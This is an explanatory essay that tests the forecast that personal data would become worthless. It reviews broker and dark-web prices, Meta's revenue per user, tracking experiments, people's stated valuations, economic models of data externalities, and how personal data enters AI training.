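# The falling value of personal data and the supply of training data for AI

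## The forecast that personal data would lose its value

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It includes names and addresses, as well as records of what someone bought, searched for or typed into a chatbot. Companies use it to target advertising and detect fraud. Some collect it from their own customers, and others buy it from data brokers, which sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too, because they train their models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it about people.

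In 2017 two researchers in Greece, one from a school of electrical engineering and the other from a department of shipping and transport, made a blunt prediction about what this information would be worth. Anagnostou and Lambrou (2018), in *A review of approaches to the value of privacy*, forecast that the lasting facts about every person would soon be common knowledge among companies and that their price would collapse. (The paper first appeared in September 2017 and its figures date from that summer; the current version bears a later date.)

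If companies get little for personal data, they might gather less of it. AI developers would then have less to train on, and AI might advance more slowly, or more safely. Anagnostou and Lambrou did not extend their forecast to AI, since their subject was social networks and advertising. Whether prices are falling and whether a fall would have these effects are separate questions, and both need checking.

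### From merged files to "zero value"

The argument begins with how data brokers behave. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered nine brokers to disclose information about their business and found that seven had shared data with another broker in the study (FTC, 2014). Their files covered nearly every consumer in the country and could include guesses about a person's religion, income or health that were based on other data, not on anything the person had disclosed about those subjects. Anagnostou and Lambrou concluded that brokers who keep swapping and merging files will all end up with the same complete picture of everybody.

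They argue that a complete picture of a person requires little data. They cite research on Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a band, a brand or a friend's post, and report that about 300 Likes are enough to predict a person's undisclosed traits with close to 100% accuracy. The next few Likes then add nothing, and once the merged files are complete, no other data adds anything either.

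The study behind that figure tested how well a computer could judge personality, which is far from knowing everything about a person. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, used Facebook Likes to predict how 86,220 volunteers had scored on a 100-question personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Judgments by Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about the same people correlated at 0.49. The number 300 comes from another comparison in the study. According to a University of Cambridge announcement, *Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), the computer needed 10 Likes to judge a person's personality better than a colleague did, 70 to do better than a friend, 150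 to do better than a family member and 300 to do better than a spouse.

An earlier study supports the forecast better. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict a wide range of traits. Given one Black and one white user at random, their model could tell which was which 95% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican the figure was 85%, and for relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes it was between 65% and 73%. Sorting a pair is easier than picking the members of a small group out of a crowd, so these percentages make the model look more accurate than it would be at that task. To measure how accuracy grows with data, the researchers also ran the predictions for 500 users with at least 300 Likes each, using one random Like,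 then two, and so on up to 300. A single Like gave better predictions than guessing, and each additional Like improved them by less.

The evidence therefore supports diminishing returns, but not the claim that the picture of each person is "complete". If accuracy levels off well short of certainty, more Likes will not help much, but a different kind of record, such as purchases or movements, still might. In any case, half of the volunteers in the 2013 study had 68 Likes or fewer. One of the brokers in the FTC's study was also adding more than three billion data points to its database every month, which suggests that it did not consider its data complete.

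Even if we accept the complete picture, two different mechanisms could push the value of a record towards zero, and Anagnostou and Lambrou treat them as one. The first is repetition. A company that already knows a customer's age gains nothing from learning it again, so the record's marginal value, meaning the value of one more unit given what the holder already has, is nil. The second is copying. Data is non-rival, meaning that any number of companies can use the same fact without using it up. Once they all hold it, none of them can charge another for it, though it remains as useful as before.

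*Privacy by design in big data* (2015), an overview of privacy-enhancing technologies, had already argued that personal data keep their value only while they are scarce and hard to get. It concluded that the data industry should protect that scarcity in its own interest, but Anagnostou and Lambrou thought the trading system had too many gaps for the industry to do so.

### What companies would collect instead

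Their forecast of worthlessness covers only static data, meaning facts about a person that change slowly, such as age, address or income bracket. They did not predict an end to data collection. Dynamic data is a continuing record of what a person is doing, such as location, searches or messages. They sum it up in the question "where is John Doe, and what is he doing now?" The answer is worth less next week than it is today, so a company cannot stockpile it and has to keep collecting.

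They expected social networks and search engines to concentrate on extracting dynamic data and to control who else could have it. They also expected these companies to get more out of advertising and to move into new fields, including politics. They thought ordinary users would find it harder to protect their data and would be less likely to receive anything for it.

The research on Likes gives the distinction some support, because Kosinski and colleagues were less accurate at predicting things that change. They suggested that relationship status was relatively hard to predict because it varies over time. Satisfaction with life was harder still, with a correlation of only 0.17. They thought this might be because Likes build up over a long period while moods change, which would make old Likes a poor guide to how someone feels today.

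Static and dynamic data are hard to separate, though. A Like records something a person did on a particular day, yet both studies used Likes to infer lasting traits. A company that collects dynamic data can therefore infer many of the static facts from it.

### Three prices for the same record

"Value" has at least three meanings in this argument, and they can move in different directions. Take a supermarket loyalty card, with invented numbers. A shopper lets the supermarket record every purchase and gets $50 a year in discounts. That $50 is the compensation price: what a person receives, in money or services, for giving up their data. The supermarket sells the record to a maker of baby food, in a bundle with a million others, for five cents a household. Five cents is the resale price, what a buyer pays a company that already holds the data. The supermarket also uses the record itself, to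 choose which coupons to send and what to stock, and makes an extra $80 a year from the household as a result. The $80 is the value in use. (Anagnostou and Lambrou point out a ceiling here: no food seller can gain more from a customer's data than the customer spends on food.)

Now suppose two rival chains begin to sell lists of the same households. The baby-food maker can shop around, so the resale price drops to a fraction of a cent. The coupons still work, so the data's value in use doesn't change, and the supermarket has no obvious reason to cut the discount. Someone who looked only at the market for lists would conclude that this shopper's data had become worthless.

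Anagnostou and Lambrou discuss all three. They review an auction that researchers held in Spain to find out what internet users would accept for their data, describe the brokers' market, and estimate what Facebook earns per user. But they switch between these measures. Early on they note an apparently wide gap between the value people put on their data and the revenue companies make from it. In their conclusions they find that the two roughly agree, and then forecast "zero value" without specifying which value they mean.

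Common knowledge among companies should indeed lower the resale price. The expectation that users will go unpaid concerns the compensation price. The forecasters also expected companies to get better at extracting value in use, and estimated that Facebook's yearly revenue per user had risen about tenfold since 2009. On the most charitable reading, the forecast is about the resale price of static data.

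### Where records about people enter an AI model

A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed it a huge body of text, cut into tokens (units that are often parts of words), and adjust the numbers to make the model better at predicting the next token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a "base model", which is generally not yet fit for practical use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, states that two of them were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material in a stage the developers call mid-training.

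Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers show it worked examples, or they ask people to judge its answers and reward it for the ones people prefer. In mathematics and programming, they can reward correct answers directly, a method the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Much of this practice now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model attempts a task and gets a score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that supply them, describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the office messaging program Slack. In the imitation of Excel, a model might have to turn raw figures into a table of revenue by region. A grading program compares the result with a reference solution, and the developers use the scores to reinforce the approaches that worked.

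Records about people can enter at each of these stages. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, which contains a lot of information about people. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. They found credit card and passport numbers in it and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés. The collection came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI and Anthropic also use Common Crawl, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says it filters its training data to reduce the personal information in it.

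Personal data also enters training through conversations with chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers as they stood in May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI lists interactions with ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex as training data, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic lists chats and coding sessions that users have allowed it to use, along with its own employees' use of internal models. Neither company specifies the stage of training at which it uses chats. Both also obtain private datasets from third parties and describe these datasets only vaguely.

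To get realistic practice tasks, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Barber and Denain note that companies with their own products, such as the coding firm Cursor, can build tasks from user data. Workplace records are now for sale too. Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that in November 2026 a US judge let Google buy the defunct airline's employee data for AI training.

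Advertisers buy personal records to reach the people in them, while AI developers say they use personal data for a different purpose. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the personal data in the company's training material as incidental and useful only for teaching models about language and how to respond to it. The company also undertakes to detach chats from the user's ID before using them. If this account is accurate, the developer discards the link to the person that the advertiser pays for, so the two have no particular reason to put the same price on a record.

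### The chain of claims

The route from cheap data to slower or safer AI runs through four claims:

1. Personal data gets cheaper. The answer could differ between the compensation price, the resale price and the value in use, and between a home address and a live location.
2. Companies therefore collect less of it. A low price is bad news for anyone who sells data, but a company that gathers data for its own use is closer to a buyer, and buyers like low prices. Anagnostou and Lambrou expected companies to turn towards dynamic data, which they would have to keep collecting.
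3. AI developers therefore have less to train on. For this to follow, the records that companies stop collecting must be ones that developers would have used. Developers must also lack a substitute, such as work they commission or synthetic data (training material that a model produces).
4. AI development therefore slows down, or becomes safer. A shortage could bring about either of these without the other.

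The argument depends on all four claims, but a later one could be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, AI developers might run short of text even if the price of home address data never changed.

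## Whether personal data has become cheaper

Anagnostou and Lambrou forecast that the price of static data would collapse, but they gave no price history for it, and nobody seems to have compiled one since. The available evidence consists of scattered price lists, some purchases by researchers, one company's accounts and a few experiments. Whether data looks cheaper depends heavily on which of these sources is used.

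### What brokers charge

The best-known prices date from June 2013, when Emily Steel of the *Financial Times* saw what data brokers were charging. *What Is Personal Information About You Actually Worth?* (JL, 2013) reposted her article. A person's age, sex and location cost as little as $0.0005, or 50 cents per thousand people. Income details and shopping histories cost $0.001. Industry sources told Steel that most people's entire profile sold for less than a dollar.

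The cheapest facts therefore cost a twentieth of a cent four years before Anagnostou and Lambrou made their forecast, so the price had very little room to fall. Steel also wrote that companies competing to gather information were pushing prices down. Anagnostou and Lambrou had a similar mechanism in mind, but Steel gave no earlier prices, so we can't tell how far they had already dropped.

Rarer facts cost more. LeadsPlease sold the names and addresses of people with cancer, diabetes or depression for $0.26 each. In a radio interview, WFAE's *What Your Data's Worth* (2014), Steel explained that sensitive facts are harder for brokers to get, and that drug companies and other marketers want them. Data on couples who have just got engaged or are expecting a baby also costs more, because they are about to make choices that will shape their spending for years. But sensitive data can also be cheap.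 A witness told a US Senate hearing that one company was selling lists of rape victims for as little as seven cents a name.

A decade later, researchers at Duke University approached brokers as customers. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) contacted 37 brokers, 11 of which were willing to sell the data she asked for. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) bought eight lists of service members, veterans and their families from three brokers. The table compares some of the brokers' prices with Steel's.

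| Year | What the buyer gets | People on the list | Price per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Age, sex and location | Priced per thousand | $0.0005 | JL |
| 2013 | Names and addresses of people with an ailment | Smaller orders | $0.26 | JL |
| 2013 | The same | 50,001 to 100,000 | $0.14 | JL |
| 2023 | "Ailment Contacts" | 5,000 | $0.275 | Kim |
| 2023 | Mental health records from another firm | 10,000 | $0.20 | Kim |
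| 2023 | The same | 435,780 | $0.06 | Kim |
| 2023 | Service members' contact details | 5,000 | $0.125 to $0.20 | Sherman and colleagues |
| 2023 | Contact details, income, net worth, credit rating, religion and more | 4,951 | $0.213 | Sherman and colleagues |
| 2023 | Identifiable military data, as advertised | Much larger orders | $0.01 | Sherman and colleagues |

The closest comparison is the ailment list, which was priced at 26 cents in 2013 and 27.5 cents in 2023, a modest fall after inflation. Even this comparison is shaky, because the sellers may be different companies, and Kim describes the records as "aggregated", so her broker may not have been selling quite what LeadsPlease sold.

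Order size affects the price of data far more than the year of sale does. One of the brokers Kim studied cut its price per record by 70% for a buyer who took 435,780 records instead of 10,000. Someone who compared a small order from 2013 with a large one from 2023 would mistake this kind of bulk discount for a fall in the price of data.

The Duke purchases support the forecast in one respect, because extra static facts cost almost nothing. One broker charged 12.5 cents for a service member's contact details. In a separate order, it charged 12 cents for contact details plus age, sex, marital status, estimated home value and interest in gambling. Another charged 20 cents for contact details and about 22 cents for a list that also had 15 checkboxes for health conditions, although that second order was three times as large. Buyers seem to be paying for a person they can contact, and they get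 details such as religion or net worth almost free. It is unclear whether this was already true in 2013. The Duke team also found location data on sale but did not buy any, so the purchases provide no evidence about the price of dynamic data.

Comparing prices like these can give a false impression of a dramatic fall. IPdigIT's *Putting a price on privacy* (2014) quotes some American prices from *Exploring the Economics of Personal Data*, a survey of valuation methods by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: $0.50 for an address, $2 for a date of birth and $35 for a military record. The military record is presumably the history of someone's service, which is a different product from the line on a mailing list for which Sherman and colleagues paid 20 cents, so the difference of more than 99% between the two prices doesn't show that military data has lost that much value. The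 $2 birth date is also 4,000 times the price that Steel reported, at about the same time, for age, sex and location together. Since hardly any time had passed, that gap must come from how brokers package and sell the data.

Public marketplaces, where companies list datasets for other companies to buy, offer limited evidence of a trend because most listings are free or show no price. In 2021, *What Is the Price of Data?* surveyed nine marketplaces and 27 data providers and found hundreds of thousands of products, of which fewer than ten thousand were not free and showed a price. Their median price was a few thousand dollars for a whole product, not for one person's record. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,147 listings from nine marketplaces. Sellers showed a price on 30.5% of them, gave away 42% and wanted to negotiate over the rest.

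Neither survey followed the same products over time, and both included plenty of data that is not necessarily about people, such as financial data. Sun and colleagues built their collection because sellers had no standard benchmark for setting prices. So there appears to be no consistent series of resale prices for personal data.

### Stolen data

The prices criminals charge for personal data are easier to find, and headlines about what "your data is worth" often rely on them. According to the security company DarkOwl, a stolen US Social Security number costs roughly $1 to $6, and a kit with a name, address, Social Security number and date of birth costs $20 to $100. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* (2026) attributes falling prices for stolen logins to oversupply. Accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase once sold for about $610 and now sell for $107 to $250. Health records have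 stayed at $250 to $310 because a patient can't replace a medical history.

These prices reflect how many logins thieves have stolen and how much fraud a buyer can commit before someone notices. We can learn little from them about a shop's decision whether to record its customers' purchases. They also don't measure the harm to victims. *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), by the Joint Economic Committee Minority, estimates the cost of data breaches using official statistics in which the median loss from identity theft is $200.

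### What Meta earns per user

Companies that use data themselves rarely publish what it is worth to them, so commentators tend to use revenue per user instead. Anagnostou and Lambrou put Facebook's revenue per user at about $2 in 2009. They expected about $20 for 2017, based on $4.23 in the first quarter.

The figure has kept rising. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026). Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September. That is $17.75 per daily user in three months, nearly as much as the forecasters expected for the whole of 2017. Adding the $117.1 billion that Meta (2026) reported for the first half of the year brings the nine-month total to about $50 per daily user.

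However, the $50 and $20 figures are not directly comparable. The older figure is based on people who used Facebook at least once a month, and the newer one on people who use any of Meta's apps on a given day. Fewer people use a service daily than monthly, so a daily count makes revenue per user look larger. A fairer comparison is with the third quarter of 2025, for which the same calculation gives about $14.50. On that basis, revenue per user rose by about 23% in a year.

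This does not show that data became 23% more valuable. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each one. Showing people more ads requires no new knowledge about them. The higher price could come from better targeting, but also from stronger demand for advertising or from better AI, which Meta says has accelerated its business. Meta reported that its average price per ad had already risen by 9% in 2025.

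Even the level of revenue per user is a poor guide to what the data is worth. Anagnostou and Lambrou pointed out that a social network makes money from members who do almost nothing on it, because their presence gives others a reason to join. Meta could also sell some advertising while knowing nothing about its audience, as television channels did for decades. Revenue also leaves out Meta's costs, which were $51.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including a legal settlement of almost $10 billion. Company accounts do not show what Meta would make without the data, so they do not show the data's value in use.

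### How to reach $393,785

Estimates that ignore this problem can be almost any size. Web3 Foundation's *The Hidden Price of Free* (2026) values the average American's data at $6,563 a year and $393,785 over a lifetime, which it compares to the price of a typical home. The foundation funds decentralised technology meant to give users control over their data, and it advises readers to take its perspective into account.

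Its model starts with the revenue of 129 companies, including AI developers, hardware makers and data brokers as well as advertising platforms. It attributes part of that revenue to personal data, then adds an estimate of benefits that the companies "do not book in their year's accounts", such as training future models and the advantages of a larger network. Finally, it divides each region's total by a number of people, capped at the region's number of internet users.

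The estimate of $6,563 per person per year is hard to reconcile with the size of the industry. If 300 million Americans are online, the total is about $2 trillion a year, over ten times Meta's worldwide revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The lifetime figure is the yearly one multiplied by 60, for the years between a person's 13th and 73rd birthdays. This assumes that the data will be worth as much in 60 years as it is now.

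The foundation also describes two lower estimates by Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email. In 2024 Proton divided the advertising revenue of Google and Facebook by their users and got at least $700 a year for an American. In 2026 it used prices from advertising auctions and got $1,605, with individual profiles ranging from $31 to $17,929. Anagnostou and Lambrou had divided Facebook's stock market value by its users and got about $150 in total, which they treated as an upper bound. The estimates differ because they use different companies, kinds of revenue and periods, not because of much disagreement about how the advertising business works.

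### Advertising without tracking

A better way to value data is to remove it and measure the lost income. Researchers have done this with third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise the same browser on many websites. Advertisers use them to infer a visitor's interests and to check whether an ad led to a purchase, and the record they build up is dynamic data.

When Ravichandran and Korula (2019) disabled third-party cookies in a field experiment at Google, websites' ad revenue fell by 52%. Johnson (2013) estimated that a complete tracking ban would reduce publishers' revenue by 38.5% and advertisers' surplus (what they gain from advertising beyond what they pay for it) by 45.5%. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) reviews these and several other studies and reports losses ranging from 6% to 65%.

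The review attributes this enormous range partly to disagreement over how to measure a cookie's value. Experiments of this sort are also hard to extrapolate from. If only some visitors lose their cookies, advertisers can shift their spending to visitors they can still track and pay very little for the rest. If everyone lost their cookies, advertisers would have no tracked visitors to switch to on those websites, and might keep paying reasonable prices for untracked ones. The 52% could therefore overstate what a general ban would cost.

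On the other hand, advertisers could leave those websites altogether. The review cites an estimate by Deighton and Kornfeld (2020) that ending all online tracking would shift $32 billion to $39 billion of revenue from the open web to companies such as Meta, Google and Apple, which have plenty of data from their own services. If that is right, one company's data becomes more valuable when its competitors lose theirs.

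Tracking data is worth a good deal to the companies that use it, though nobody can say precisely how much. The experiments don't show whether it is worth more than it used to be, because they used different methods on different websites and no one repeated the same test at regular intervals.

### What people ask for their data

Researchers cannot easily observe how much users value a free service, so they have tried asking people to name a price for their data.

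In 2013, Carrascal and colleagues published the results of the auction in Spain that Anagnostou and Lambrou reviewed. It was a reverse second-price auction, designed to get honest answers. Each participant states the lowest payment they would accept, and the lowest bidder sells for the amount of the second-lowest bid. Since a seller's own bid does not set their payment, exaggerating only raises the risk of losing a sale they would have been happy with. Participants wanted about €25 for facts such as their age, sex, address and economic status, and about €7 for a record of their browsing.

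People asked more than three times as much for static facts about themselves, such as their address and income, as for their browsing records. Companies price the two in the reverse order. Brokers include the static facts for almost nothing, while browsing records support a large part of online advertising. People may have felt that their address and income revealed more about them, or could do them more harm, than a list of websites.

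Surveys produce even higher figures. The security company Trend Micro asked more than a thousand consumers what a trusted third party should pay for access to various kinds of information. Trend Micro's *How Much is Your Personal Data Worth?* gives an average of $59.80 for health information and medical records, over 200 times what Kim's broker charged for an ailment contact. Part of the gap exists because a medical record contains much more than the name of a condition. The respondents also had nothing to lose by naming a high price, because no sale depended on their answers.

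People can demand much less for their personal data when they are actually shopping. In an experiment described by Anagnostou and Lambrou, Beresford and colleagues (2012) sold two similar DVDs online. One was €1 cheaper but required the buyer to give personal details, and almost everyone chose it. When the researchers set the prices equal, buyers split about evenly between the DVDs, so about half gave their details even though they could have avoided it at no extra cost.

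People's valuations of their data also depend on how a researcher frames the offer. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports an experiment with real payments in which participants supplied personality data that could identify them, then decided whether to sell it to another participant. When the experimenter highlighted that the buyer could make money by reselling the data, fewer people agreed to sell, and those who did wanted more money. Fear that more people would see the data did not explain the effect. Some participants may have found it unfair for someone else to profit from their data, or wanted a share of the profit. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Collis and colleagues in which people revised their valuations after learning the market value of their data.

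Stated and market values thus measure different things. A person selling their data has to consider all the possible consequences of giving it up, including ones they can only guess at. A broker's customer pays for one more copy of a record that others may already hold, and will use it for a specific purpose, such as mailing a leaflet.

Companies have occasionally made real offers. Amazon offered users $10 in 2019 to let it track them around the web, and in 2020 the German publisher Spiegel began charging €5 a month for a version of its site without ads or tracking, according to *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions*. Spiegel's price covers the absence of ads as well as privacy, so it doesn't show what readers would pay for privacy alone. These offers, like the Spanish auction, are single observations. Even if someone reran the auction today and people asked for €50, it would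 be hard to know whether they valued their data more or had read more news about data brokers.

### Which prices moved

Prices have fallen most clearly in criminal markets, for stolen logins and some kinds of account, but those declines have little to do with lawful collection. In the lawful trade, basic static facts were already close to free in 2013, at a twentieth of a cent. They may have become cheaper since, perhaps much cheaper, but a further fall would make little difference to anyone. Lists of people with particular illnesses seem to have kept roughly the same price for a decade, at least before adjusting for inflation. Anagnostou and Lambrou were right that static facts would be cheap, but such facts were already cheap when they wrote.

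Meta's revenue per user and the price it charges for an ad have certainly risen. Neither isolates the value of data, but both are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in that value, and the cookie experiments suggest that tracking accounts for a meaningful part of advertising income. There is no trend to report in what people receive for their data, since most of them were getting a free service in 2013 and still are.

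## Why the price paid for personal data is low

Most people receive no money for their data, and brokers sell basic facts about them for a fraction of a cent. The data may not be worth much, but economists have developed two other explanations. The price paid to people may be low because they reveal things about one another, which leaves each of them with less to protect. The price brokers charge may be low because buyers expect them to keep selling the same data to the buyers' competitors.

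### What other people reveal about you

If your sister sends a DNA sample to a testing company, the company also learns a good deal about your genes. This is a data externality, which means that one person's data affects others because it reveals something about them too. You might then accept a small payment for your own sample, since the company already knows much of what it would reveal.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a model. A platform wants to estimate each user's "type", a number that stands for whatever it wants to know about the user, such as how much they would pay for a holiday. Each type has a variance of 1 before the platform sees any data. A user's data equals their type plus a random error, which also has a variance of 1. The information the platform gains is the reduction in the average squared error of its estimate, which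 ranges from 0 if it learns nothing to 1 if it learns the type exactly. Each unit of this information is worth 1 to the platform, and keeping it private is worth v to the user.

Suppose your type and another user's have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the types are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If only the other user shares, the platform learns r²/2 about you. If you both share, it learns 2/(4 − r²). Your decision to share adds the difference, which is (2 − r²)²/(2(4 − r²)). The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays you v times that amount, which is just enough to cover the privacy you lose by accepting.

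| Correlation (r) | Learned about you if only the other user shares | Learned about you if both share | Payment to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50v |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.41v |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.22v |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17v |

As the correlation between the two users' types rises from 0 to 0.9, the platform learns roughly 25% more about each user and pays each less than half as much. Above a correlation of about 0.85, it can buy both users' data for less than it would pay for one user's data alone. The platform still pays something when the types are identical, because each signal contains errors and a second signal helps average them out.

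The users care about privacy equally in the top and bottom rows. People's willingness to hand over data for very little is therefore poor evidence that they don't mind losing it, although commentators often interpret it that way.

### How a bad trade can go through

If v is below 1, the information is worth more to the platform than the privacy is to the user, so the trade creates value overall and the low payment only determines who gets the gains. If v is above 1, the trade destroys value, but the platform may still profit from it. With a correlation of 0.9, the platform will buy both users' data as long as v is below about 2.8.

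Suppose v is 2. Each user receives 0.44 and loses privacy worth 1.25, so each ends up 0.81 worse off. The platform pays 0.44 per user for information worth 0.63. A user who refused while the other sold wouldn't do any better, because the other user's data would still cause them a privacy loss worth 0.81 and they would receive nothing.

Both users would be better off if both refused to sell, and neither would then want to change their mind, because a lone seller would lose 1.00 in privacy and the offer is only 0.44. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both sell and one where both refuse, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the one it prefers. The platform could not easily guarantee that both sell, because it would have to offer one user 1.00 and the other 0.44, a total of 1.44, which is more than the 1.25 that all the information is worth. So the harm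 in this example depends on each user expecting the other to sell. That assumption is weak with two people, but it seems reasonable for a platform that already has data on billions.

People also differ in how much they value privacy, which the model represents as v. Anyone with a v below 1 always sells. If these people resemble others who care a lot about privacy, the others lose some privacy whatever they do, and some will give up and sell too. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the total harm can exceed the total benefit, in which case closing the data market would be an improvement. In an example with two communities of ten people each, a fairly weak correlation between the communities was enough to cause this. The market works well if the people who value privacy most are unlike everyone else.

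Competition between platforms doesn't reliably help users. A second platform can attract people because fewer similar users there share data that reveals information about them, and payments for data may rise as a result. But users are then split between two networks when they would benefit more from a single large one.

### What happens with many people

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, apply the idea to a large population and specify what the data is for. A data company pays consumers for their data and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. The consumers see the data as well and may learn something about what they want. The payments depend on how well the data predicts what a consumer is willing to pay, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Each consumer receives 3/8 of the improvement that their own data makes to the prediction, and the producer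 pays the company 1/4 of the prediction's quality for every consumer. (The fractions come from the simple demand curve in the model.)

To see what this does, suppose that consumers already know exactly what the product is worth to them. Suppose also that half of the producer's uncertainty about any one of them concerns something they all share, such as whether the product is in fashion. If the company strips the names from the data, the formulas give these payments:

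| Number of consumers | Payment to each | Payment to all of them | What the producer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.0375 | 0.375 | 1.375 |
| 100 | 0.00375 | 0.375 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.000375 | 0.375 | 125 |

The producer is buying an average, and one more person barely changes the average of a thousand. The payment to each person therefore shrinks as fast as the population grows, so the total stays constant. The total is constant only because of the numbers chosen here, but Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the errors in people's data are independent, it stays below a fixed ceiling and can fall as more people join. The company's profit, however, grows in proportion to the number of consumers.

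In the example with 1,000 people, each consumer loses about 0.19 because the producer sets better-informed prices, and receives 0.0004 in compensation. The producer gains 0.125 per consumer and pays all of it to the data company. Consumers lose more than the producer gains, so the trade leaves consumers, the producer and the data company worse off in total.

A large population also mostly removes the weakness of the two-person case, which is its reliance on people's expectations. A company could instead pay the first person to sign up as if nobody else would, the second as if only the first had, and so on. The total payment would then grow with the logarithm of the population, so it would still be negligible per person on average.

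This result depends on removing the names, because other people's data reveals what you have in common with them but not how you differ from them. A company that wanted records it could link to individuals would have to keep paying each person a meaningful amount, however many people it had records on. In the model, the company prefers to remove the names because it saves more on payments to consumers than it loses in fees from the producer. It still keeps group labels such as location if the market is large enough. The model fits some real businesses, such as the market research company Nielsen, which pays households for their data and sells it as local averages, but it fits the brokers' lists of named people much less well.

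### When sharing helps

In both models, trades can also benefit people, and Bergemann and colleagues find cases in which too little data is traded. Suppose patients have unrelated needs for a treatment but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their data would expose the shared mistake and help each of them decide. But no patient's data reveals what another patient needs, so the company can't buy any of it at a discount and can't make a profit.

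*The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) shows that these results depend on whether people's data are substitutes or complements. If any one person's data adds nothing to everyone else's, the data are substitutes, and a company can collect all of it for free even though the collection harms people. If the data is worthless unless it is complete, the data are complements, and the company has to compensate every person in full. In Ichihashi's example of complements, a platform needs data on both a buyer's taste and a seller's product to tell whether the two are a good match, because either one alone reveals nothing about the match.

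These results reverse if people benefit from the data collection. When people's data are substitutes, the company still pays nothing, but it can't charge people for the benefit either, because anyone who refused would get the same benefit from everyone else's data. A zero price is then the best outcome for consumers. So we can't tell from the price alone whether people are getting a bad deal.

Some people may gain from a disclosure that harms others. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, considers a shop that passes on information about a customer to an insurer. In the paper's example, customers value a policy at either 3 or 1, and the insurer charges 3 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the customer will pay it. Suppose the disclosure raises the insurer's estimate of that chance for a similar customer from 30% to 35%. Her price rises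 from 1 to 3, although she may never have dealt with the shop. If the estimate for another customer fell from 35% to 30%, that customer's price would drop to 1. The effect disappears under perfect competition between insurers, because prices would then depend on costs, not on what each customer might pay.

Data markets can fail even when each person's data reveals nothing about anyone else. In *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024) study a platform that protects its users by mixing big and small spenders so that a merchant can't tell them apart. The small spenders keep prices down for everyone in the mix, but they have no reason to consider the benefit to others when they decide whether to sell their data. As a result, too few of them may join, and in some cases no one sells any data.

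### Do people ignore the effect on others?

These models assume that people consider only themselves when they sell. Gerhards, Friehe and Weber tested this in an online experiment, which King's Business School describes in *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025). Participants named the payment they would accept for disclosing information. When disclosure would cost another participant an expected €2, they asked for about €0.60 more on average, so they took account of less than a third of the harm. Prompts to think about social norms reduced willingness to sell by a further 10% to 12.5%.

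The participants knew that a disclosure could harm someone, and by how much. A person accepting an app's terms of service knows neither, so the assumption that people act purely out of self-interest is probably more accurate outside the laboratory.

The same ignorance creates a problem for the theory, though. People will accept less because others have already revealed information about them only if they have some idea that this has happened. Most users never negotiate a price, and many would probably accept a free service without thinking about data. None of these papers measures how much of the low price comes from externalities and how much from inattention or the lack of an alternative service. They do establish that people can be paid close to nothing for their data even when it is valuable and they care about their privacy.

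### Possible remedies

In principle, a tax set separately for each person could discourage exactly the data sales that do more harm than good. To set it, the government would need to know how much everyone values privacy and how closely people resemble one another, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider impractical. A uniform tax is simpler, but it would also block useful sales.

One proposed remedy is a trusted intermediary that would edit the data before the platform saw it. If you refused to sell your data and another user agreed to sell theirs, the intermediary would remove the part of their data that predicts you. In the model behind this proposal, this never does worse than closing the market. However, the intermediary needs your data to work out what to remove, so you would have to trust it with the information you wanted to keep private. The editing must also remove a lot when people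 are very alike. At a correlation of 0.9, data that reveals nothing about you can resolve at most 19% of the uncertainty about the other user.

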